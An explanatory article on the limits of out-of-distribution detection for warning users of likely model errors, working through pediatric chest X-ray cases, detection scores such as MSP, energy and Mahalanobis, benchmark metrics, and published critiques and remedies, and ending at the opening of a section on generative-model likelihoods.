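# Limits of out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for user warnings

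## What is an out-of-distribution input, and why warn a user about one?

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples, called training data, and usually does well on new inputs of the same kind. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. An OOD detector is software that tries to identify such inputs as they arrive. One proposed use is to warn the user that the model's output may be wrong.

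For example, a developer might train a program on chest X-rays of adults, and a hospital might then give it an X-ray of a small child. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, using Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product trained on 262,445 adult X-rays and cleared in Europe for patients aged 14 and over. They ran it on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14. It correctly reported whether a relevant finding was present for 89.7% of the children aged 7 to 14 and 78% of those aged 2 to 6.

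Anatomy probably explains much of the gap. The thymus, a gland in the upper chest that is large in small children, casts a shadow that the software may classify as an enlarged heart. A young child's heart also takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so a proportion that signals disease in an adult can be normal in a toddler. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts using four adult datasets, then tested them on images of healthy children under 11. The classifiers gave more false alarms for younger children, regardless of which adult dataset they were trained on, and adjusting the image contrast did not fix the problem. The researchers also found that children make up under 1% of patients in public imaging datasets, so the mismatch is likely to recur.

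Still, the commercial product was right about most of the children. An earlier test of the same software on 2,273 children's X-rays, *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, found an accuracy of 87.5%, which rose to 96.9% when the researchers excluded enlarged hearts and children aged two or younger. A doctor who knows only that a patient is unlike the training data therefore doesn't know much about whether the output is wrong.

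### Kinds of unfamiliar input

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples came from. It describes, roughly, which inputs turn up and how often. Developers have only a sample from it, such as the adult X-rays that certain hospitals took in certain years. An input drawn from the training distribution is called in-distribution, or familiar. In practice, researchers count an input as familiar if it comes from the same source as the training data. A familiar input can still be rare, such as an X-ray of an adult with an unusually shaped chest. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may simply be an uncommon draw from the training distribution.

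Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Under covariate shift, the input looks different, but the right answer is still among those the model can give. Examples include a blurred photo of a cat shown to a cat-dog classifier and the child's X-ray, for which the possible answers are still "enlarged heart" and "no enlarged heart". Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class for which the model has no label, so no answer it can give is right. Li and colleagues use the example of a cat-dog classifier asked to label an airplane. Agarwal and colleagues describe a medical case, a four-year-old with a malformation of the veins and lymph vessels in the chest wall. The software correctly marked an abnormality, but the malformation was not among its ten possible findings, and it reported fluid around the lung and consolidated lung tissue instead.

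Researchers also divide unfamiliar inputs into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a test around a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source. Chest X-rays from other hospitals served as examples of covariate shift. Bone X-rays and CT scans were the near-OOD group, and handwritten digits, textures and photos of everyday objects were the far-OOD group. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) describes how a classifier trained and tested only on chest X-rays will label an X-ray of a knee as showing lung disease. Under Yang and colleagues' grouping, the knee X-ray would presumably count as near-OOD, even though no doctor would confuse it with a chest X-ray.

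### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector gives each input $x$ a number, the novelty score $S(x)$, and compares it with a cut-off, the threshold $\lambda$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, write the rule as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (OOD)}, & S(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 \text{ (familiar)}, & S(x) < \lambda. \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the software flags an X-ray that scores 0.8 but not one that scores 0.6. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. The flag is internal to the software, and a warning is a message that the designer may choose to show the user in response to it.

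To grade a detector, researchers run it on a set of familiar inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more novel than a random familiar one. Say three familiar adult X-rays score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two unfamiliar children's X-rays score 0.4 and 0.9. The child's X-ray scores higher in five of the six adult-child pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure how well any particular threshold will perform. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) add in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that it is not ideal when one group is far more common than the other.

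FPR95, where FPR stands for "false positive rate", is measured at a fixed threshold, and lower is better. Yang and colleagues treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass unflagged when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. If 950 of 1,000 familiar adult X-rays pass, and 300 of 1,000 unfamiliar children's X-rays also pass, the FPR95 is 30%. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A low FPR95 therefore means few missed unfamiliar inputs in the first paper and few needless flags in the second.

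### From a flag to a better decision

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. Their example was a diagnostic model that should have passed a difficult patient to a human but did not. A detector would supply the missing warning. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) mocked up such a warning for a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. When the X-ray appeared to be a child's, a short phrase and a red box marked the input as anomalous. A longer version added typical images from the training data for comparison.

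For that message to do any good, three things have to be true:

1. The detector recognises unfamiliar inputs.
2. Unfamiliar inputs go with wrong outputs.
3. A warned user decides better than an unwarned one.

The warning helps only if the detector flags the input, the model's output is wrong, and the doctor makes a better decision as a result. A detector that gives children's X-rays the same scores as adults' X-rays won't flag them. If it does flag them but the model reads them well, doctors learn to doubt good outputs. And even if the output is wrong, the warning doesn't help a doctor who ignores it, or who discards the output and then makes a worse decision alone.

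Warnings also prevent only a small share of errors when each step works only part of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 errors in a month, 60 of them on unfamiliar inputs. The detector flags half of those 60, and the warned doctors correct a third of the flagged errors. The system has then prevented 10 of the 100 errors, without subtracting the correct outputs that doctors discarded because of needless warnings.

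Experiments in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) give reason to doubt that novelty is a good stand-in for error. Using it as one relies on an assumption that is easy to take for granted, that a network should perform well on data similar to its training data and poorly on other data. How much worse a model performs on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the model. The review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* lists a 2023 comparison by Hardie of two adult-trained systems for finding nodules in lung scans. Between adults and children, the share of nodules found fell from 83.9% to 68.4% for one system and from 95.5% to 53.1% for the other, so the system that was better on adults was worse on children. The eight physicians who saw the mock-up alert of Radensky and colleagues disagreed about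 its value.

### Where does "in-distribution" end?

All of this assumes a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues show how hard that boundary is to find. They took a standard image classifier, a ResNet-34 network, and the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. They then brightened the images in steps.

| Brightness factor | Share of images classified correctly |
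|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

The images don't determine where out-of-distribution begins, so the researchers had to choose a threshold for their experiments, and they chose factor 3. At factor 2, the images have changed and the classifier's accuracy has fallen by about 13 percentage points, but it still gets four in five right. At factor 3, a detector that flagged every image would still flag more correct outputs than wrong ones. The classifier labels one of the paper's example images, a cat, correctly at all four levels. At the most extreme level, even the true labels become doubtful, and the researchers question whether one washed-out image of a dog should still be labeled a dog.

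Guérin and colleagues discuss one solution, which is to call a set of images out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it drops below a level that the user chooses. If the user requires 90% accuracy, everything from factor 2 upwards is out-of-distribution, while at 50% only factor 4 is. This definition is unambiguous once the level is set. But it applies to a set of images and a particular model, and a warning has to be about the single image on the screen.

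An out-of-distribution input could also be defined as one outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. For pins on a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. An image is a point with one coordinate for each pixel value, so a model would be considered safe inside the hull of its training images and at risk outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that practically every new image is outside. They cite a theorem about $N$ points spread evenly in a ball of $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull goes to 0 unless $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$. The result is a limit, so it only suggests a scale for any given $d$, but the formula gives about 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions,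 and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

Most test images also fall outside the hull of the training images when they are represented by enough of the features that a trained network computes internally. Balestriero and colleagues took a network with 512 such features, picked some at random, and measured how many test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Yet classifiers do very well on ordinary test images, and the authors conclude that lying outside the hull does not indicate poor performance.

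Guérin and colleagues infer from this that only the training data themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. That is right as a definition, but it should not count for too much in practice, because the hull is just one way to draw a boundary. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also finds that the CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull, but not too far outside, with the extent of extrapolation about 27% of the hull's diameter. Distance from the training data may well be informative even when knowing whether an input is inside or outside the hull is not. But distance is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a threshold.

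Benchmarks define out-of-distribution (OOD) by convention, and the conventions differ. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one. For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some region must hold more than $\delta$ of the new distribution's probability and less than $\epsilon$ of the reference distribution's, however small $\epsilon$ is. In effect, the two distributions must have almost no overlap. Images of cars meet this definition when the reference dataset contains animals, but X-rays of children would not when the reference dataset contains adults, since a fifteen-year-old's X-ray can look much like a young adult's. The same paper counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Under this definition, an ideal detector should not flag most children's X-rays, although Yang and colleagues note that other researchers treat covariate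 shift as a sign of OOD. There is reason to use this broader sense for warnings meant to protect patients.

The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is no clearer. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to sort other datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did on them. Their far-OOD group includes OpenImage-O, which *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) gives as a common example of near-OOD. That paper also cites recent work that treats semantic shift as continuous.

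### From density to softmax

Checking a network's inputs for novelty predates the term "out-of-distribution detection". In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors and studied how the degree of novelty relates to the reliability of a network's outputs. He applied this to monitoring oil flow in pipelines. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues restate the proposal as fitting a second model to the probability density of the training inputs and refusing to predict where that density is low, because the classifier has probably seen too few examples there to decide reliably.

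In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a method that takes less computation because it doesn't fit a density. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, and they used the largest probability as the input's detection score. This probability is misleading if taken literally, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But correctly classified inputs tended to get higher values than misclassified or unfamiliar ones, and comparing the values was often enough to tell them apart. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as two problems and ran separate experiments on each, though they used the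 same score for both.

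## How do detectors decide that an input is unfamiliar?

Many detectors, including Hendrycks and Gimpel's, reuse a classifier that someone has already trained, so a developer can add one without retraining anything. A neural-network classifier works in two stages. Its earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the features. Its last layer combines the features into one raw score for each of its $K$ classes. These raw scores are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

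$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

A detector can compute a novelty score from the logits, from the features, or from the outputs of several classifiers. Papers often define their scores so that a high value means "familiar". The formulas here reverse the sign of those scores, so that a high $S(x)$ always means "novel".

### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel's score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Written as a novelty score, it is

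$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

Suppose someone gives a cat-dog classifier a photo of an airplane, and it outputs logits of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is $e^6/(e^6+e^1)$, or about 0.99, so the novelty score, which is one minus the top probability, is 0.01. The classifier then gets a photo of a dog, badly lit and taken from behind, and outputs logits of 1.2 for "dog" and 1.0 for "cat". The top probability is 0.55 and the novelty score is 0.45. A detector with a threshold of 0.2 flags the dog but not the airplane.

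The classifier has no third option, so the softmax has to divide all of the probability between "cat" and "dog". The airplane's 0.99 therefore means only that its features favour "cat" over "dog". That could happen if the classifier separates cats from dogs partly by pointed shapes, and the airplane has some. MSP measures how close the choice is between the known labels, and that choice may not be close even when the input is an airplane.

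An OOD detector should accept the familiar dog and flag the unfamiliar airplane, so both decisions are mistakes. Still, a user may well want the warning about the dog, because a label with a probability of 0.55 is wrong almost half the time if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The airplane is the worse failure for the user, who gets no warning that the label "cat" is wrong.

The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the underlying function as the logarithm of the summed exponentials. With the sign reversed, the novelty score is

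$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The largest logit dominates this sum, so an input gets a low novelty score if it produces a large logit for any class. The airplane scores −6.01 and the dog −1.80, which puts them in the same wrong order as MSP does. But the two scores can disagree, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. An airplane with logits of 1 and −4 would still get a top probability of 0.99, but its energy score would be −1.01, above the dog's, and a suitable threshold would flag it. The energy score measures how strongly the input supports at least one known label. Two related scores are the maximum logit, which ignores the smaller logits, and the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when the classifier spreads them evenly.

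### Distance from the training features

A detector can also check where an input's features lie. Photos of cats tend to produce similar features, so they form a cluster in the space of possible features, and photos of dogs form another. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the distance from an input's features to the centre of the nearest cluster, adjusted for how widely the training features spread in each direction.

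The developer first computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$. A single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ then records the spread of all $N$ training inputs around their class means:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top,$$

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

In an example with two features, the cat cluster is centred at (0, 0) and the dog cluster at (10, 0). The training features have a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second. An input at (2, 0) scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while an input at (0, 2) scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$. Both are two units from the centre of the cat cluster, but cats hardly vary along the second feature, so a departure of that size is much more unusual there.

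This score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data. It can catch the airplane despite the 0.99 if the classifier computes some feature on which airplanes differ from cats and dogs. Other distance-based detectors measure the distance to the nearest training inputs instead of using clusters.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a set of classifiers that a developer trains on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree where the data settle the answer and may disagree elsewhere. For $M$ networks with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, the uncertainty of their average prediction splits into two parts:

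$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right) + I.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which for two classes ranges from 0 bits when one label has all the probability to 1 bit when both are equally likely. The term $I$ measures how much the networks disagree. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from limited data. The average entropy of the individual networks measures ambiguity in the input itself.

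If two networks both give a blurred photo probabilities of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", the entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit and their disagreement, $I$, is 0. If one network instead gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives "dog" 0.99, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so $I$ is 0.92 bits. A detector that uses $I$ would flag the photo in the second case but not in the first. Because $I$ measures whether networks trained on the same data disagree about the label, the detector would not flag a photo of an airplane that both networks label "cat" with a probability of 0.99.

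### The argument that these are the wrong questions

None of these scores directly measures whether an input came from a different source than the training data. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (Li et al., ICML 2025) argues that this mismatch is fundamental and that a better formula can't fix it. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, so training it on cars and trucks doesn't require it to learn what separates both from a dog. Because this is a position paper, its experiments concentrate on cases where detectors fail, which matters when interpreting its numbers.

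A detector can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified about 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it photos of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. This is unsurprising, because training didn't require the network to distinguish cats from other furry, four-legged animals.

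To find out how often a network's features fail to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, researchers built what they call an oracle. They took the features of four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each network, trained a linear classifier on examples of both kinds of image. They then tested it on images it had not seen. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet, so the oracle stands in for the best that a feature-based detector could do. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. The researchers call the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible.

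That word is a little too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features of the layer next to the output. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better. But a detector that uses the same features without any unfamiliar examples is unlikely to come close to the oracle, and in the experiments it usually didn't.

Much of the remaining gap comes from features that don't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis score counts a departure along any feature, relevant or not. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the choice did not transfer to other kinds of unfamiliar images. For one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from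 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, made detection considerably worse on close-up photos of textures and on photos of plants and animals. A developer therefore can't tell which features to keep without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

Logit-based scores fail in both ways the cat-dog example illustrates. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, such as a keyboard, a mouse and a screen on a desk, so more than one label would be right. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photos. The photos are familiar by definition, because they come from the dataset the networks learned from, but the networks' label uncertainty was much higher on them than on other ImageNet photos. When the researchers compared only these photos with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the logit-based scores fell to about 0.6.

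A network can also label unfamiliar inputs confidently. In a small test, a network trained to tell cars from trucks labeled dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as it had for real trucks. Larger networks have similar problems. On photos of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class, every logit-based score tested did about as well as guessing at detecting that they were unfamiliar.

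MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images. The maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy also averaged over 60%. Given 1,000 unfamiliar images and 1,000 familiar ones, a system with MSP's average performance would miss about 665 of the unfamiliar images and flag 50 of the familiar ones.

### Do all detectors confuse novelty with uncertainty?

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, provide independent evidence about what different scores measure. They ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. They then split the familiar test images into those a network classified correctly and those it got wrong. A score that measures only novelty should separate unfamiliar images from both groups equally well and not separate the two groups from each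 other.

The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training inputs, and GRAM uses statistics from many layers of the network.

| Detector | Unfamiliar against correctly classified images | Unfamiliar against misclassified images | Misclassified against correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| KNN | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
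| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

As Li and colleagues would predict, MSP separates unfamiliar images well from familiar images that the network classifies correctly, but much less well from those it misclassifies. GRAM separates unfamiliar images equally well from both groups, and its score doesn't indicate which familiar images the network has misclassified. The criticism that detectors confuse uncertainty with novelty therefore applies to scores based on the output probabilities, but not to every detector that a developer can attach to a trained classifier. The averages include very easy cases, such as handwritten digits given to a network trained on photos, so the values near 0.9 shouldn't be taken as typical of hard cases.

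The table also shows a trade-off for warning design. A warning built on GRAM would track novelty more closely than one built on MSP, but it would not help catch errors on familiar inputs. MSP would catch some of those errors, but its warnings would be harder to explain because a flag could mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that it is familiar but difficult.

### Proposed remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve detection, and Li and colleagues tested most of them. The smallest change is to combine a logit-based score with a feature-based one, in the hope that each catches what the other misses. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP score, and also tried ViM, an established detector that mixes features with logits. The sum helped some networks on photos of textures, but on ImageNet-OOD and on photos of plants and animals it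 was not clearly better than one score alone. Logits are computed from features, so when a dog and a cat have the same features, they also have the same logits, and combining the two scores can't separate them.

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. During training, the developer adds a second set of images, the outliers, and penalises the network for favouring any label on them. The training loss is

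$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u).$$

$f(x)$ is the network's output, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ is an even split of probability over the classes, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. If the airplane with logits of 6 and 1 were a training outlier for a cat-dog classifier, it would add a loss of 2.51 before weighting. The lowest possible loss is 0.69, which occurs when the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5. Training therefore pushes the airplane's top probability down toward 0.5, where MSP can flag it.

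Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using outliers from another collection of small photos. Detection improved on most of the datasets that contained new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The classifier also became less accurate on familiar images, and its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10 percentage points. This is probably because a network trained to be uncertain about a wide range of images also becomes uncertain about unusual photos of cats. A warning system based on outlier exposure could therefore cause some of the errors it warns about, probably on inputs like the child's X-ray.

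The most direct remedy is to add a class for everything else, so that the cat-dog classifier can output "neither". Like outlier exposure, this needs examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". They tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "other" class. The approach can work where a developer can predict which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. A hospital could collect knee X-rays and train a chest X-ray classifier to reject them. But if the hospital could collect enough labeled X-rays of children, it might do better to train the classifier to classify them.

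Ensembles and related Bayesian methods, which keep a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single setting, are meant to isolate the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty concerns the label, and that it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. A Bayesian classifier trained on unlimited photos of cats and dogs could become certain of its weights, even though it could still be shown an airplane. They illustrated this with a linear last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks from fixed ResNet-18 features. As they added training data, the uncertainty about the layer's weights shrank and detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary classifier.

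This objection is less convincing for ensembles of whole networks. A linear layer on fixed features has few weights, and enough data will determine them. Large networks can give the same outputs on every familiar input and still differ elsewhere, so more data of the same kind may not remove their disagreement about an airplane. The experiment doesn't test such ensembles, but it does show that a Bayesian method isn't guaranteed to flag unfamiliar inputs and can perform worse as the training set grows.

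The last remedy is scale. Networks that learn from more varied images compute more varied features, and some of these may separate inputs that a small classifier confuses. Li and colleagues found that scale helps: with MSP, the FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model, which Meta trained on a large collection of images without class labels. But even the oracle, a classifier given examples of both groups, had an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD with that model. The best real detector did worse than the oracle at every model size they tested, and much of that gap closed when they used the unfamiliar images to select features.

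Some of the improvement from scale may also come from networks having already seen similar images. In a wider comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues noticed a jump in detection for networks whose training had included ImageNet-21K. The ImageNet-OOD images come from this same larger collection, so those networks had already encountered the classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

### Replies and later evidence

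The case for scale has become stronger since then. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without adjusting the network to the task. They also simplified the Mahalanobis score to ignore classes and measure the distance to one overall mean. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.864 for the small DINOv3 model, 0.923 for the medium one and 0.970 for the large one. Results on harder datasets also improved with size. Their own more elaborate detector had almost no advantage over the simple distance once the network was large enough.

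These results count against a pessimistic reading of Li and colleagues, that detection would stay poor however good the features became. They count less against the central argument, which is about classifiers trained only on the familiar classes. DINOv3 learned without class labels from a very large set of images, so its training encouraged features that a cat-dog classifier would never need. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 was already a strong basis for detection, but that training it further to classify ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four unfamiliar datasets. Learning the task seems to have removed some of the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

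Classifiers may lose more of the information that detectors need when all the training images are of one kind, as in medicine. Knowing that an image is an X-ray helps a detector to reject a holiday photo, but it doesn't help a classifier to tell one disease from another when every training image is an X-ray. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions about training, the classifier discards such information completely. Real networks probably discard only part of it, and the paper also derives bounds for that case.

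*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tests a fix in which a second network, the teacher, guides training so that the classifier keeps more of this information. Across eight datasets that each contain one kind of image, this lowered the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score on images of a different kind from 25.6% to 13.9% for a ResNet-50. The teacher's features alone gave an FPR95 of 1.1% on those images, but 81.2% on new classes of the same kind of image. A hospital detector with these error rates would reject nearly every holiday photo but miss most X-rays that show a disease outside the classifier's list.

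A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily make a better detector. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 networks and found that detection improved with accuracy up to about the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, which gets 76% of ImageNet images right, and then declined slightly. Some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of images, raise accuracy but squeeze the features into a smaller region, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Several top-ranked detectors did best on the ordinary ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop and test them. A hospital that upgraded its classifier would therefore have to test the detector again, because more accurate diagnoses might come with less reliable warnings.

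Published benchmark gains can also be inflated, because researchers often choose a detector's settings with the help of unfamiliar images and then test it on other images from the same dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated gain to this practice and proposes holding back a whole dataset from the tuning. Useful features have been found not to transfer from one unfamiliar dataset to another, which suggests why this matters. The gains from new formulas are often small anyway. For example, the detector that Park and colleagues introduced in 2026, which measures how sharply the energy function curves around an input, improved the average AUROC by 1.63% and lowered FPR95 by 2.30%.

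Few researchers seem to have responded directly to Li and colleagues. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) discusses their paper by name and largely supports it. Balachandran compared detectors that learn only from familiar data with a linear classifier that, much like the oracle, also learns from labeled unfamiliar data. Across 19 test settings, the linear classifier reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without unfamiliar data matched it. The gap varied widely. For memos held out of a collection of scanned documents, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.937 and the linear classifier 0.985. For one newsgroup held out of a collection of online posts, the detectors reached only 0.51 to 0.60, while the linear classifier reached 0.882.

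Balachandran also found that some apparent failures come from badly built tests. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on the memos, far worse than guessing, because memos were among the network's training classes and the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After he removed memos from the training classes and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but the error is easy to check for. He looked for it in 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no sign that it was widespread.

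Vision-language models offer a way to ask a question closer to the right one. A model such as CLIP learns from images and their captions, and it can measure how similar an image is to any phrase. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, describe a detector called NegLabel that uses this ability. It compares the image with the names of the known classes and also with a long list of other words, the negative labels. With $a(x,t)$ for the similarity between image $x$ and phrase $t$, the share of similarity that goes to the known classes is

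$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)},$$

where $t_c$ are the known names and $\hat t_m$ the negative labels. The detector flags an image when this share is low, so the novelty score is $1 - s(x)$. With invented similarities of 8 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 991 for "airplane", the known names get 0.9% of the total, and the detector flags the photo. A softmax over "cat" and "dog" alone would have given "cat" a probability of 0.89.

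NegLabel thus tests whether an image matches a known name better than the other names on a list. This avoids the main objection to a cat-dog classifier, since the model has learned what airplanes look like. But the list has to contain something that resembles the unfamiliar input, which is a milder form of the problem with the extra class. NegLabel also uses negative labels that are as unlike the known names as possible. For a cat-dog classifier, this would tend to leave out words such as "fox" and "wolf", the animals the detector would most need to recognise.

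Large models and vision-language models are still bad at detecting unfamiliar images when the images are difficult enough. Rozumnyi and colleagues assembled 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that, on close inspection, belong to none of its classes. They tested eight classifiers, including one built on the largest version of DINOv3, with 21 detectors each, and the best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4%. No combination they tried got below 51%, even when they included vision-language models.

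## Why do generative models sometimes rate unfamiliar data as more likely than their training data?

Unlike a classifier, which learns only to tell its own labels apart, a generative model trained on images estimates a probability density $p(x)$ over the images themselves. This density should be high for the kinds of image common in its training data and low elsewhere, so a detector can use $-\log p(x)$ as the novelty score. Bishop proposed this kind of check in 1994, and it needs neither labels nor examples of unfamiliar inputs.

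The usual training method also seems to push the density in the right direction. Developers choose the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the average log-density of the $N$ training inputs,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n;\theta).$$

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested deep generative models as detectors and found that models trained on photos of cats and trucks assigned a higher density to photos of house numbers than to the training photos. They had expected the opposite. A density has to integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so raising it on the training photos means lowering it somewhere else, and one would expect house numbers to be among the images that get a lower density.

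### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

The tests covered three kinds of model, each of which gives an image an exact or approximate likelihood. Glow is a normalizing flow, which turns an image into a list of numbers through reversible steps. Training pushes those numbers towards a Gaussian distribution. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it.

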